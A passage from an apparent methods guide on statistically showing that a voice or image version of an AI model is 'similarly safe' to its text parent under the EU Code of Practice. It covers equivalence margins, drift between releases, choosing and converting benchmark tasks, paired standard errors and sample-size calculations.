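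In that case, the developer can set an absolute cap, such as a true success rate of 2%. A model that fails all 300 tasks could still have a true success rate of about 1%, because the one-sided 95% upper bound after no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. With a 2% cap, a new version would pass if it completed one of the 300 tasks (an upper bound of 1.6%) but not if it completed two (2.1%).

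The same reasoning applies to safeguard failures. If a model's refusal rate for harmful requests drops from 99% to 94%, its safeguard score falls by only 5 points, but six times as many harmful requests get through. A developer with a high safeguard score should therefore set the ratio or cap on the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

### The EU rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

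A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code of Practice only if it scores no higher than its reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks can be "light-weight". The European Commission does not say how small a margin must be to count as "negligible".

"Margin of error" is ambiguous too. Statisticians normally use it for sampling uncertainty, often half the width of a 95% confidence interval. On that reading, the phrase limits how imprecise the benchmark can be, and a 60% score on 300 questions would probably not qualify, because its margin of error is 5.5 points. The phrase could also mean a small difference that providers may ignore, like the margin in a non-superiority test. The next sentence of the rule supports this second reading, since it lets providers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk, but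 it doesn't put numbers on "minor" or "material" either.

Providers must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. A wider safety margin requires the new model to score lower, whereas a wider margin of error lets it score higher. In the hacking example, the developer split 10.3 points into a 5-point tolerance and a 5.3-point reserve. A provider that chose a 9-point tolerance and a 1.3-point reserve could also claim to follow the rule.

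Providers must run their evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", so text benchmarks alone would be hard to defend if people could misuse the model through speech. Providers must also consider known differences in architecture and affordances (what the model can access and do), so a voice version could fail the test even if all its scores were the same as its parent's. The version of the rule on the Future of Life Institute's website doesn't mention architecture or affordances, but specifies that the benchmarks should measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.

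The benchmark condition makes sense only for capabilities, since a lower safeguard score means more risk. Providers must address safeguards under a separate condition on differences in safety mitigations.

These gaps matter because the classification saves providers a lot of work. They can skip external evaluators before release and don't have to give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk they have identified, they can also skip the six-monthly updates that the code otherwise requires for their most capable models. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos described the clause as broad. He said that if a company trained Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, showed that Opus was safe and applied similar mitigations to the other two, it would have very little left to do for them.

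Providers have to explain to the EU's AI Office how a model meets the conditions and give details of their safety margins. They could also state the difference they allowed, the scale they used and when they chose both.

### Margins chosen after the results

Suppose a voice version scores 4 points above its parent, with a 90% interval from +1 to +7. A developer that sees this result before setting a margin can choose 8 points and declare that the scores match. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages choosing or changing a margin after seeing the results, because it is hard to prove that they didn't influence the choice.

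Even with a fixed formula, the margin can depend on the trial's results. In the 1990s, US regulators used a sliding scale for antibiotics, with a margin of 20 percentage points if the better drug cured 70–79% of patients, 15 points for 80–89% and 10 points for 90% or more. Nobody knew the margin for certain until the trial was over, and a few extra cures could change it by 5 points.

A developer that bases its margin on the parent's score also uses a result it already knows. This is harmless if it sets the margin before testing the new version, even informally. It should choose the benchmarks at the same time, because otherwise it could keep only those on which the parent is furthest from the threshold.

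Another approach is to calculate the smallest margin at which both halves of TOST would succeed, rather than choose a margin. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested whether eight AI models could tell that someone had altered their internal computations. The study measured the probability that a model reported a change more strongly after a real alteration than after a sham one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was about 50.07% over 11,216 pairs of trials. By this method, Ferrara found that the models' advantage over guessing was less than 0.15 percentage points.

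For an observed difference $d$ with standard error $s$, the smallest margin that would establish equivalence is

$$m_{\min} = |d| + 1.645s.$$

An equivalence test passes at any margin larger than the distance from zero to the further end of the 90% interval. A non-superiority test passes at any margin above the interval's upper end, $d + 1.645s$. In the hacking example, the voice version's result supports any non-superiority margin above 3.6 points, but only equivalence margins above 9.6 points.

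Publishing this number lets readers apply their own standards, and the developer can't improve it by choosing a convenient margin. But readers still have to judge whether the difference is acceptable. Few people would object to a bound of 0.15 points, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a bound of 9.6 points is small enough. The European Medicines Agency also warns that drawing conclusions from the observed interval is equivalent to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins until it fails, which can produce extra false positives when a trial also tests secondary outcomes. A developer should therefore fix the margin in advance and report the tightest supported margin alongside the test result.

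### Drift from release to release

Small increases can add up if a developer compares each release only with the previous one. Suppose the margin is always 5 points and each version's true score is 4 points higher than the last. With a large enough test, every version passes. But if the first score is 60%, the next four are 64%, 68%, 72% and 76%, so the fourth new version is above the 75% threshold. Medical statisticians call the equivalent problem with successive drugs *biocreep*.

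One solution is to compare every release with the original, fully assessed model. With a 5-point margin, the second new version would fail because it is 8 points above the original. Another is to recalculate the margin for each release as half the remaining distance to the threshold. Ignoring sampling error, the margin after the second version would be 3.5 points, so the third would fail.

Drug regulators limit biocreep by restricting what a company can use for comparison. The FDA requires the comparison drug to have a well-defined effect, preferably one tested against a placebo. The European Commission has a similar requirement for reference models, which must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the code was published. A model whose provider skipped parts of the assessment because it was "similarly safe" would seem not to qualify, though this isn't explicit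 in the code. The standard for older models is weaker, because the provider only has to know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Comparing every release with the same old model creates a different problem, because the old model's original score may be out of date. The FDA faces a similar problem when doctors start giving patients additional medicines, because an older drug may then have a smaller effect than it did in its original trials. For AI models, better tools and prompts can raise the score of a model that hasn't changed. Suppose the parent from the hacking example scores 66% with current methods instead of 60%. Its upper bound is now 70.5%, and half of the remaining distance to the threshold is 2.2 points.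 A developer that kept the old 5-point margin would be using one more than twice as large as its own rule permits. It should therefore retest the parent whenever its testing methods improve.

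## Choosing and converting the evaluations to repeat

A margin applies to the score on a particular test, so the developer must also decide which of the parent's tests to run on the new version. Repeating them all would defeat the purpose of carrying the parent's verdict over, but repeating only the convenient ones could miss the tasks that matter. The developer also has to convert many text tasks into speech or pictures, and some no longer work once converted.

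### Which risk areas depend on the modality

Drug companies face a similar problem when they want to sell a drug in one part of the world after testing it in another. ICH E5, an international guideline from 1998, lets them avoid repeating every trial. Pharma Focus Asia describes its three steps. The first is to check that the original data are complete. The second is to ask whether the drug's effect is likely to depend on ethnic factors, which include genetics, diet and medical practice. The third is to decide whether the company needs a *bridging study*. Hsiao, Tsou and colleagues describe this as a supplementary study in the new region that allows regulators to extrapolate from the foreign data. *Implications of ICH-E5* (Gupta, 2011) gives the purpose as minimising duplication.

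An AI developer can follow the same steps. If nobody tested the parent for harmful manipulation, there is no manipulation result to carry over. For each risk area it did test, the developer can ask how much the result is likely to depend on the modality. Knowledge of pathogens probably depends on it fairly little, so a small bridging set may be enough. Hacking involves code, which is awkward to speak. Manipulation could change completely when the model gains a human-sounding voice, so it needs mostly new tests.

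The analogy is weaker for a separately trained voice model, because a drug is chemically the same in Tokyo and Paris.

### What the subset must represent

Within each risk area, the subset needs tasks of varying difficulty, including some that the parent fails. It also needs the same formats as the full test, because a model that answers spoken multiple-choice questions well may still lose track of a task that takes 40 turns.

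Above all, the developer should repeat the tasks that decided the verdict on the parent model's risk. If the safety committee cleared the parent mainly because the model failed a set of long laboratory-planning tasks, a quick biology quiz is a poor substitute. For GPT-6 Astra, the virus-shell test would be an obvious choice because the model scored close to the provisional Critical threshold on it.

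### Random, stratified and threshold-focused selection

In the hacking example, the parent answered 180 of 300 questions correctly. Suppose that 120 of the questions are easy, 120 medium and 60 hard, judged by how long human experts need, and that the parent solved 114 of the easy questions, 60 of the medium ones and 6 of the hard ones. The developer has the resources to convert 60 questions to speech. The standard errors below are for a voice version with the same abilities as the parent.

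| Selection | Easy | Medium | Hard | Standard error of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 24 | about 24 | about 12 | 6.3 points |
| Stratified | 24 | 24 | 12 | 4.8 points |
| Threshold-focused | 0 | 0 | 60 | no overall score |

Random selection is unbiased, but an unlucky draw could contain as few as 7 hard questions or as many as 17. Stratified selection sets the number of questions at each difficulty level in advance, then draws at random within each level. A purely random sample would need about 105 questions to be as precise as the stratified one.

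Suppose the voice version matches the parent on easy and medium questions but solves 30% of the hard ones instead of 10%. Its overall score rises by only 4 points, within the 5-point margin. In the stratified sample, the expected number of hard questions solved rises from 1.2 to 3.6, a difference that could easily be attributed to chance. With all 60 hard questions, the expected number rises from 6 to 18. A committee that had relied on the parent's failure at hard tasks would want to know about this improvement. The developer can measure both the overall score and performance on hard questions by running the stratified sample plus the other 48 hard questions, then weighting each difficulty level by its share of the full test to calculate the overall score.

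Defining "hard" questions as those the parent got wrong creates false differences. Suppose the parent has an even chance of solving each medium question, and the developer selects the 60 it failed. An identical model would solve about 30 of them, so the score would appear to rise from 0% to 50%. Running the parent again on the selected questions removes the part of this effect that comes from luck. The selection would still favor questions that hit the parent's particular weak spots, which another model may not share, so difficulty labels that don't depend on the parent's results are safer.

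The same bias can affect safeguard tests. For one set of GPT-Live tests, OpenAI chose recordings of real users, focusing on cases where its older voice models, which power Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT, had not given ideal responses. This is a good way to check for improvement on known weaknesses, but it favours the new models in any comparison with the old ones.

### Predicting a full score from a few items

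Some researchers try to choose a small set of questions from which they can predict the score on the whole benchmark. Many use *item response theory*, which comes from educational testing. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability is 1 above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance if the discrimination is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3.

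The researchers estimate $a_j$ and $b_j$ from many earlier models' answers. They then run a new model on a few questions, estimate its ability, and calculate its expected score on the rest. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues reported in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) that 100 curated questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with about 14,000 questions.

Newer methods can do better with simpler statistics. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) looked for questions whose results track the full score without duplicating one another, then fitted a regression to predict that score. Using a tenth of the questions in seven benchmarks and the results of 30 earlier models, they got a root-mean-square error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 from averaging the results on a random tenth.

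Other researchers predict a model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model capture most of the variation. Using scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, they predicted a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This median counts the five known scores as having zero error, so the typical error on the unknown ones is somewhat larger. When they predicted 27 models using only older models and five known scores, the median error was 4.83 points. That is nearly as large as a 5-point margin, and about half the models had larger errors. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends score prediction to stored answers from models that were not all given the same questions.

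### When the new model is unlike the old ones

These methods learn how earlier models behave, so they can fail badly on a model that behaves differently. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, with at least 84 models per benchmark and only 50 questions for each new model. In one experiment, the methods learned from a random set of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they learned from the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points.

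| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on the random split | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Prediction with correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The error of the previously best method became almost three times that of a plain random sample. Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method, whose error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points in a similar experiment, compared with 3.8 for a random sample. But the error barely changed when they left out a whole family of models, such as Qwen, and then predicted its scores, so it seems to matter less whether a model's family is unfamiliar than whether its level of ability is.

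The direction of the error is also a problem for safety testing. Bowyer and colleagues noticed that their predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. This method would therefore tend to underestimate a voice version that is unexpectedly good at hacking, which is the kind a developer most needs to catch.

The corrected method in the table holds up better because it uses predictions only to adjust a random sample. For $n$ sampled questions out of $N$, the estimate is

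$$\text{sample score} + \frac{N-n}{N}\,\big(\text{predicted score on the rest} - \text{predicted score on the sample}\big).$$

Suppose the voice version solves 55% of 60 randomly chosen questions out of 300. If the prediction was 57% for those 60 and 60% for the other 240, the sample was slightly too hard, and the estimate becomes $55 + 0.8 \times 3 = 57.4\%$. Poor predictions make the adjustment less useful, but they don't make the estimate consistently too high or too low. The gain is modest. In the experiment with stronger models, Zhang and colleagues got an error of 3.1 points by averaging 100 random questions, which was lower than the corrected method's error with 50. Running more questions, when possible, is usually better than correcting a smaller sample.

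### Do questions stay equally hard in another modality?

Another weakness of choosing a subset from text results is that a question that is easy to read may be hard to hear. The best-documented precedent comes from school testing. In 2015, most countries in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, switched from paper to computers. In *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study*, the OECD describes how 58 national centres prepared for the switch by randomly assigning students within each school to old questions on paper (23% of students), the same questions on a computer (35%) or new questions on a computer (42%). The target was 1,950 students per country, and the old questions filled 18 paper forms and 18 equivalent computer forms.

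The questions kept roughly the same order of difficulty, with correlations between paper and computer of 0.92 to 0.95 depending on the subject. The OECD then compared three explanations of the remaining differences:

- The computer makes every question harder by the same amount.
- Each question has its own shift, so that its difficulty changes from $b_j$ to $b_j + \delta_j$.
- The computer test also measures an extra ability, which some students have more of than others.

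Allowing a separate shift in difficulty for each question fitted much better than a uniform shift, and adding an extra ability hardly changed the students' estimated scores. Most of the shifts made questions harder on a computer, but some made them easier. The OECD therefore linked the two versions through questions that showed no significant shift, because subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not have worked.

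This was a reasonable way to put two tests on one scale, but a developer shouldn't use it to choose questions for an equivalence study, because keeping only the questions on which speech and text give the same results assumes the equivalence the study is meant to test. "No significant shift" is also weak evidence that a question hasn't changed.

The trial had too few students to support firm conclusions about single countries. After correcting for multiple tests, the OECD found a significant overall difference between paper and computer in only three of 57 national samples for science, two for mathematics and one for reading, but it acknowledged that the trial could have missed small and moderate effects. John Jerrim of University College London later reanalysed the data for three countries. *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results*, a summary by the campaign site Save Our Schools,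 reports that students on computers scored on average 22 points lower in Germany, 15 in Ireland and 11 in Sweden, and that 22 points is more than six months of schooling. The OECD replied that the trial was not designed for conclusions about individual countries, according to Tes' *More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores*. An AI developer could make the same mistake by pooling all its risk areas and then claiming that each one is unaffected.

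For AI models, question difficulty may carry over less well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same benchmark questions in different languages and found average rank correlations in difficulty of only about 0.48 for a mathematics test and 0.47 for MMLU. Discrimination was even less stable. The comparison with PISA is rough, because translation changes a question more than moving it from paper to screen does, and difficulty estimates from a limited set of models are noisy.

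The evidence for speech is more direct. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni 1,000 reasoning questions in both text and speech. It answered 233 correctly only in text and 107 correctly only in speech, so about a third of the results changed. The effect depended heavily on the type of question. Scores were the same in both modalities for navigation puzzles, but 37.6 points lower in speech for puzzles about who is lying. The average drop across the four types was 12.2 points, but leaving out the liar puzzles would have reduced it to 3.7.

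Item response theory can allow for this if the researchers have results in both modalities. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) extends it to models that work with images. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes how multimodal item response models divide both ability and difficulty into a base part, a visual part, a textual part and a joint part. A developer with only text results can't estimate the new parts, so it should draw its first speech subset at random within strata.

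### Turning text into speech

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a simple conversion method. OpenAI used its speech generator, Voice Engine, to read text prompts aloud, played the audio to GPT-4o, and scored a transcript of the answer, except in tests of the sound itself. This let it reuse its existing text datasets and scoring tools. It avoided or rewrote tasks with equations, code, or heavy use of symbols and spacing, and warned that the speech generator, rather than the model, might cause a wrong answer.

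A developer that wants to compare the new version with its parent needs a few more precautions:

1. Rewrite each task so that a listener could follow it, for example by reading out the answer options and spelling out symbols.
2. Give the parent the rewritten task as text. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of speech with the effect of new wording.
3. Generate the audio in several voices.
4. Transcribe the audio with separate software and compare the result with the script.
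5. Score both models' answers by the same rules.

Hsu and colleagues did the fourth check on 200 questions from each of their two benchmarks and found average word error rates of 4.65% and 3.28%. Serious errors can occur even when the average is low, because one garbled chemical name or missing "not" can make a task impossible. For technical tasks, an expert should listen to the audio and confirm that it contains everything needed to answer.

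### What happens when tasks drop out

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with different accents, it kept 12 MMLU subjects and left out those with heavy mathematical or scientific notation. The list included virology, college biology and computer security, but no chemistry. This gap mattered little for testing accents, but a developer who used the same list to decide whether a text model's chemical weapons verdict also applies to a new modality would have no chemistry questions to go on.

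Leaving out only some of the tasks can also mislead. Suppose a chemistry test has 100 tasks, and 40 of them contain notation that can't be read aloud. The true change in score is

$$\Delta = 0.6\,\Delta_{\text{kept}} + 0.4\,\Delta_{\text{dropped}}.$$

If the voice version scores the same as the text model on the kept tasks but 15 points higher on the dropped ones, perhaps because it comes from a newer network, the overall rise is 6 points. The developer would see no change and conclude that the new version is within a 5-point margin. In this example, any rise above 12.5 points on the dropped tasks would push the overall rise past the margin, and the test would not detect it.

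The bias can also make a model look weaker than it is. Imagine a hacking test that is half code tasks and half plain-language questions. The parent solves 80% of the code tasks and 40% of the questions, for a total of 60%. If only the questions can be converted to speech, a voice version with identical abilities would score 40%, and a careless developer might report a reassuring 20-point drop. The developer should recalculate the parent's score on only the converted questions. The shorter test also needs a new threshold, since 75% on the full test doesn't indicate the same ability as 75% on half of it.

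OpenAI justified leaving out such tasks partly by arguing that people are unlikely to speak equations or code to a voice assistant. This is reasonable for ordinary use, but someone who wants help with an attack could describe the code in words. If the new version also accepts typed text, the developer can run the dropped tasks as text. If it doesn't, the developer can write spoken tasks that need the same knowledge, such as explaining a software flaw without quoting the code. The developer should state what remains untested and publish the parent's scores on the kept and dropped tasks separately.

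### Turning text into images

Converting text to images is easier, because a developer can take a picture of the page, which preserves equations, code and layout. The likely problems are small print, long tasks that need several images, and characters that look alike, such as 0 and O. The developer can check for these by asking the model to copy out the text before it tries the task.

Converting images to text loses more. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tested how well AI models could estimate the difficulty of questions from ENEM, Brazil's national exam, with text in place of the diagrams and tables. The models made larger errors on the 393 visual questions than on the 638 others, and the increase was significant for 56 of 76 combinations of model and prompt. A picture of a written question tests whether a model can read, but not whether it can work out what went wrong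 in an experiment from a photograph, so the developer has to write new tasks to test that.

### Risks that text tests don't contain

Speech also carries information that no text test includes. Hsu and colleagues used 2,420 reasoning questions in which stress, emotion or background sound could matter. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher when it heard the audio than when it got only text, though part of the difference came from how it formatted its answers. A developer that tested only text questions converted to speech would have missed these abilities.

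OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that synthetic speech might not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real conversations, although it did vary the accent by using 27 English voice samples from people in a wide range of countries. For GPT-Live, it used both synthetic speech and recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and the two could give opposite results. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1's safeguard score was higher than its predecessor's with synthetic prompts (0.91 against 0.72) but lower with prompts from real users (0.82 against 0.88), although OpenAI said the second difference was not statistically significant. It explained that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing the model towards unsafe answers.

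Some behaviour has to be tested live. The GPT-Live models can listen while they speak, so a user can talk over a refusal or change the request halfway through an answer. A fixed recording can't respond to what the model is saying, so the tester needs a human caller or a second AI model to play the user.

Testing whether a model's tone of voice persuades people requires human listeners, because a transcript leaves out the tone. A developer could randomly assign people to read a model's argument, hear it in a flat voice, or hear it in the model's own expressive voice, and then measure how many in each group change their minds. Since the words are the same, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the delivery.

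Red-teamers can look for dangers that no test covers yet. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, and turned some of their findings into measurements. During testing, OpenAI also found rare cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. For GPT-Live, the red-teamers' topics included impersonation, speaker identification, and voices that sound like children.

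A text model can't imitate a caller's voice, so there is no parent score to use in an equivalence test. Instead, the developer can set an absolute cap on how often the behaviour may occur, or compare the new version with an earlier voice model that it has fully assessed.

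## Paired comparison, error bars and sample size

After converting a text question to speech, a developer can give the written version to the parent model and the spoken version to the voice model. A question given to both models is a *paired item*. The earlier hacking examples treated the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions, which discards useful information. When both models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores but barely changes the difference between them.

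### The standard error of a paired difference

In the hacking example, the parent answered 180 of 300 questions correctly (60%) and the voice version 171 (57%). Suppose they answered the same 300 questions, with these results:

| | Voice right | Voice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | 147 | 33 | 180 |
| **Text wrong** | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| **Total** | 171 | 129 | 300 |

Give each question a value $D_i$, which is +1 if only the voice version got it right, −1 if only the parent did, and 0 if they had the same result. The average of these values is the difference between the scores:

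$$d = \frac{24 - 33}{300} = -3 \text{ points}.$$

To get the standard error, the developer needs the variance of $D_i$, which is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The square is 1 for every question on which the models had different results and 0 for the rest. Its average is therefore the *discordance rate*, $p_d = (24 + 33)/300 = 19\%$, and the standard error is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p_d - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 - 0.0009}{300}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

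When the difference is small, $d^2$ hardly matters and $s$ is roughly $\sqrt{p_d/n}$.

The 90% interval for the difference runs from −7.1 to +1.1 points, and the 95% interval from −7.9 to +1.9. With the 5-point margin that the developer derived from the parent's distance to the threshold, the three tests give different answers:

| Test | What decides it | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 95% interval contains zero | 0.23 | not significant |
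| Non-superiority | upper end, +1.1, is below +5 | 0.0007 | shown |
| Equivalence | lower end, −7.1, is below −5 | 0.21 | not shown |

The developer can rule out that the voice version is better at hacking than its parent by 5 points or more, which is what the risk verdict requires. The two may still not be equally good, because the voice version could be 7 points worse. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't add support for either conclusion.

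With separate sets of questions, the standard error was 4.0 points and the 90% interval ran from −9.6 to +3.6. Each model would need to answer about 770 separate questions to match the precision of 300 paired ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, recommended pairing for this reason. Pairing requires no extra testing, and it improves precision whenever two models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

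### Discordance and difficulty

Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from the 60% and 57% scores alone. The two models could have had different results on anywhere from 3% to 83% of the questions, which would put the standard error between 1.0 and 5.3 points. The developer has to keep the result for each question, and outsiders can check the calculation only if the developer publishes at least the four counts in the table.

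If a test is very hard or very easy, two models can disagree on only a small share of its tasks. For example, two models that each solve 2% of tasks can disagree on at most 4% of them. Between these extremes, a hard test can have a lower discordance rate than an easy one and so need fewer questions.

The largest collection of measured discordance rates comes from a different kind of model change, compression, in which developers store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. They often then say that the compressed model performs as well as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 paired comparisons between a compressed model and its original from published question-by-question results. The median discordance rate was 12.0%, about five times the median change in score of 2.2 points, because most of the answers that became wrong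 after compression were offset by others that became right. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the two models still got different questions right.

Singh's data also show that a test's difficulty is a poor guide to the number of questions needed. The original models had a median score of 37% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 49% on MMLU, but typical discordance was 4.8% on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU. By Singh's formula, a developer who wants to show equivalence within 2 points needs 749 questions on GPQA and 2,164 on MMLU.

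Singh then audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, one of which turned out not to meet the audit's criteria. None of the other 16 had a margin declared in advance or question-by-question results for the tasks it covered. Sample size was less of a problem, since 10 of the 11 claims with enough information to assess were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula.

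Developers can't assume these figures apply to voice models. A compressed model is a close copy of its original and receives the same text, whereas a voice version has to understand speech and may have entirely different weights. In the speech experiment by Hsu and colleagues, 34% of results changed between text and speech, nearly three times the median for compression. A developer that used the 12% figure would probably plan too small a study.

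Pairing can also fail without anyone noticing. Singh included a question only if both models had received an identical prompt, and found that a public leaderboard had sometimes given the two models different questions. A developer should therefore record which script each audio file came from. Differences in scoring can distort the comparison just as much. Singh raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting answers from the same output.

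### When there are few questions

The simple formula is unreliable when there are few discordant questions. If two models agree on all 30 questions of a small test, $p_d$ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the models were certain to have equal scores.

Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, gave a better method for paired yes-or-no results, known as a *score interval*. It tries out each possible true difference $\Delta$ and re-estimates the discordance rate on the assumption that $\Delta$ is correct. Calling this new estimate $\tilde p_d$, the ends of the 90% interval are the two values of $\Delta$ for which

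$$\frac{d - \Delta}{\sqrt{(\tilde p_d - \Delta^2)/n}} = \pm 1.645.$$

For the 300 hacking questions, this gives −7.2 to +1.2, almost the same as the simple interval. For 30 questions with no disagreements, it gives −8.3 to +8.3. Even if two models never disagreed, a developer would need at least 52 questions to declare them equivalent within 5 points.

Tango simulated studies in which the new treatment was 10 percentage points worse, so that a test with a 10-point margin should wrongly pass it 5% of the time. In the worst case, with 30 pairs and a new treatment that never worked where the old one failed, a test based on the simple formula passed it 18.7% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the score test.

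The choice of statistical method also matters in one of Tango's real examples. In a trial with 44 patients, an old method of disinfecting contact lenses worked for all of them and a new one for 43. The original analysis took a non-significant difference (p = 0.5) as proof of equivalence. Tango instead calculated a lower limit of −9.6 points for the difference, only just inside a 10-point margin. The simple formula would have put the limit well inside the margin, at −6.0.

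Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the normal distribution for large samples. They simulated AI evaluations of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true scores they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With one model and 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons on small tests, both the usual interval and the bootstrap interval, which is calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed results, were much too narrow. Bayesian intervals came closest to the stated confidence level.

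This simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the method assumed the same distribution of true scores that the researchers used to generate the data. But when Bowyer and colleagues generated scores from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. Their recommendation covers tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and they deliberately set no exact cut-off. A developer with a test of that size could use Tango's interval, which needs no prior, as its main analysis and a paired Bayesian interval as a check.

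### How many questions are enough

A study's *power* is the probability that it reaches the conclusion it was designed to reach when that conclusion is true. A non-superiority test succeeds when $d + 1.645s < m$. Over many repetitions of the study, $d$ varies around the true difference $\Delta$ with standard deviation $s$, so the power is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m - \Delta}{s} - 1.645\right).$$

For 80% power, the expression in brackets must equal 0.842. Replacing $s$ with $\sqrt{p_d/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

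$$n = \frac{p_d\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{(m - \Delta)^2}.$$

Singh uses this formula and assumes a true difference of zero. With the median discordance rate of 12.0% and a margin of 2 points, the required sample is 1,855 questions. An analysis that treated the two models' results as independent would have needed 7,722.

Singh describes 1,855 as the number needed for TOST with 80% power, but the formula gives 80% for only one of the two one-sided tests. If the true difference is zero, each test has a 20% chance of failing. They can't both fail in the same study at this sample size, because one fails when the observed difference is too high and the other when it is too low. TOST therefore fails 40% of the time, and its power is 60%. To reach 80%, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282:

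$$n = \frac{0.12 \times (1.645 + 1.282)^2}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}570.$$

Both numbers assume that the models have exactly the same true score. Singh points out that the required number of questions grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. If a compressed model were really 1 point worse, TOST with a 2-point margin would need about 7,420 questions.

The table shows roughly how many questions the hacking test needs for 80% power, based on the same calculation with a 5-point margin and 19% discordance.

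| True difference, voice minus text | Non-superiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 180 | 2,900 |
| 0 | 470 | 650 |
| +1 point | 730 | 770 |
| +2 points | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| +3 points | 2,900 | 2,900 |

If the voice version is truly 3 points worse at hacking, a small study can show that it isn't materially better (non-superiority), but showing equivalence takes about 16 times as many questions. A developer that needs only non-superiority for its risk verdict can therefore save a lot of work by saying so in its plan. If the voice version is a little better than its parent, the two tests need about the same number of questions.

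By this calculation, 300 questions were too few. If the two models were exactly equal, the study would have had a 63% chance of showing non-superiority and a 27% chance of showing equivalence. With the 60-question subset from the earlier example and 19% discordance, the 90% interval extends 9.3 points either side of the observed difference, so the voice version would have to score more than 4 points below its parent to pass a non-superiority test. A subset this small is useful for detecting large changes, but not for ruling out a 5-point rise.

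The developer has to estimate the discordance rate before the study. Running the parent twice on the same text questions gives a rough minimum, since any disagreement between the two runs is due to chance. A pilot with speech gives a better estimate. At a rate of 34%, as in Hsu and colleagues' experiment, a 5-point margin would require about 840 questions for non-superiority and 1,165 for equivalence, assuming no true difference. Halving the margin would quadruple both numbers. A study that has to succeed in several risk areas also needs higher power in each.

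Many specialised tests are smaller than this. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, to check whether three pairs of measurement settings gave equivalent results. It compared their Brier scores, which measure how far a model's stated confidence is from what actually happened, against a preregistered margin of 0.015. All three comparisons were inconclusive. In one, where the settings differed in how randomly the model chose its words, the interval excluded zero, so there was a difference, but it was unclear whether the difference was larger than the margin.

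The researchers were right to report these results as inconclusive. To have 80% power for non-superiority with 198 questions, each scored yes or no, a developer would need a margin of at least 6.1 points at 12% discordance and 10.3 points at 34%. In Singh's data, even for the newer compressed models, whose scores changed least, only 17% of comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points. Another 6% showed a significant difference, and almost all the rest showed neither.

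### Several answers to each question

If a developer can't write more questions, it can ask the existing ones more than once. Language model outputs are partly random, so the same model may solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next. This randomness, rather than the modality, causes some of the discordance between text and speech.

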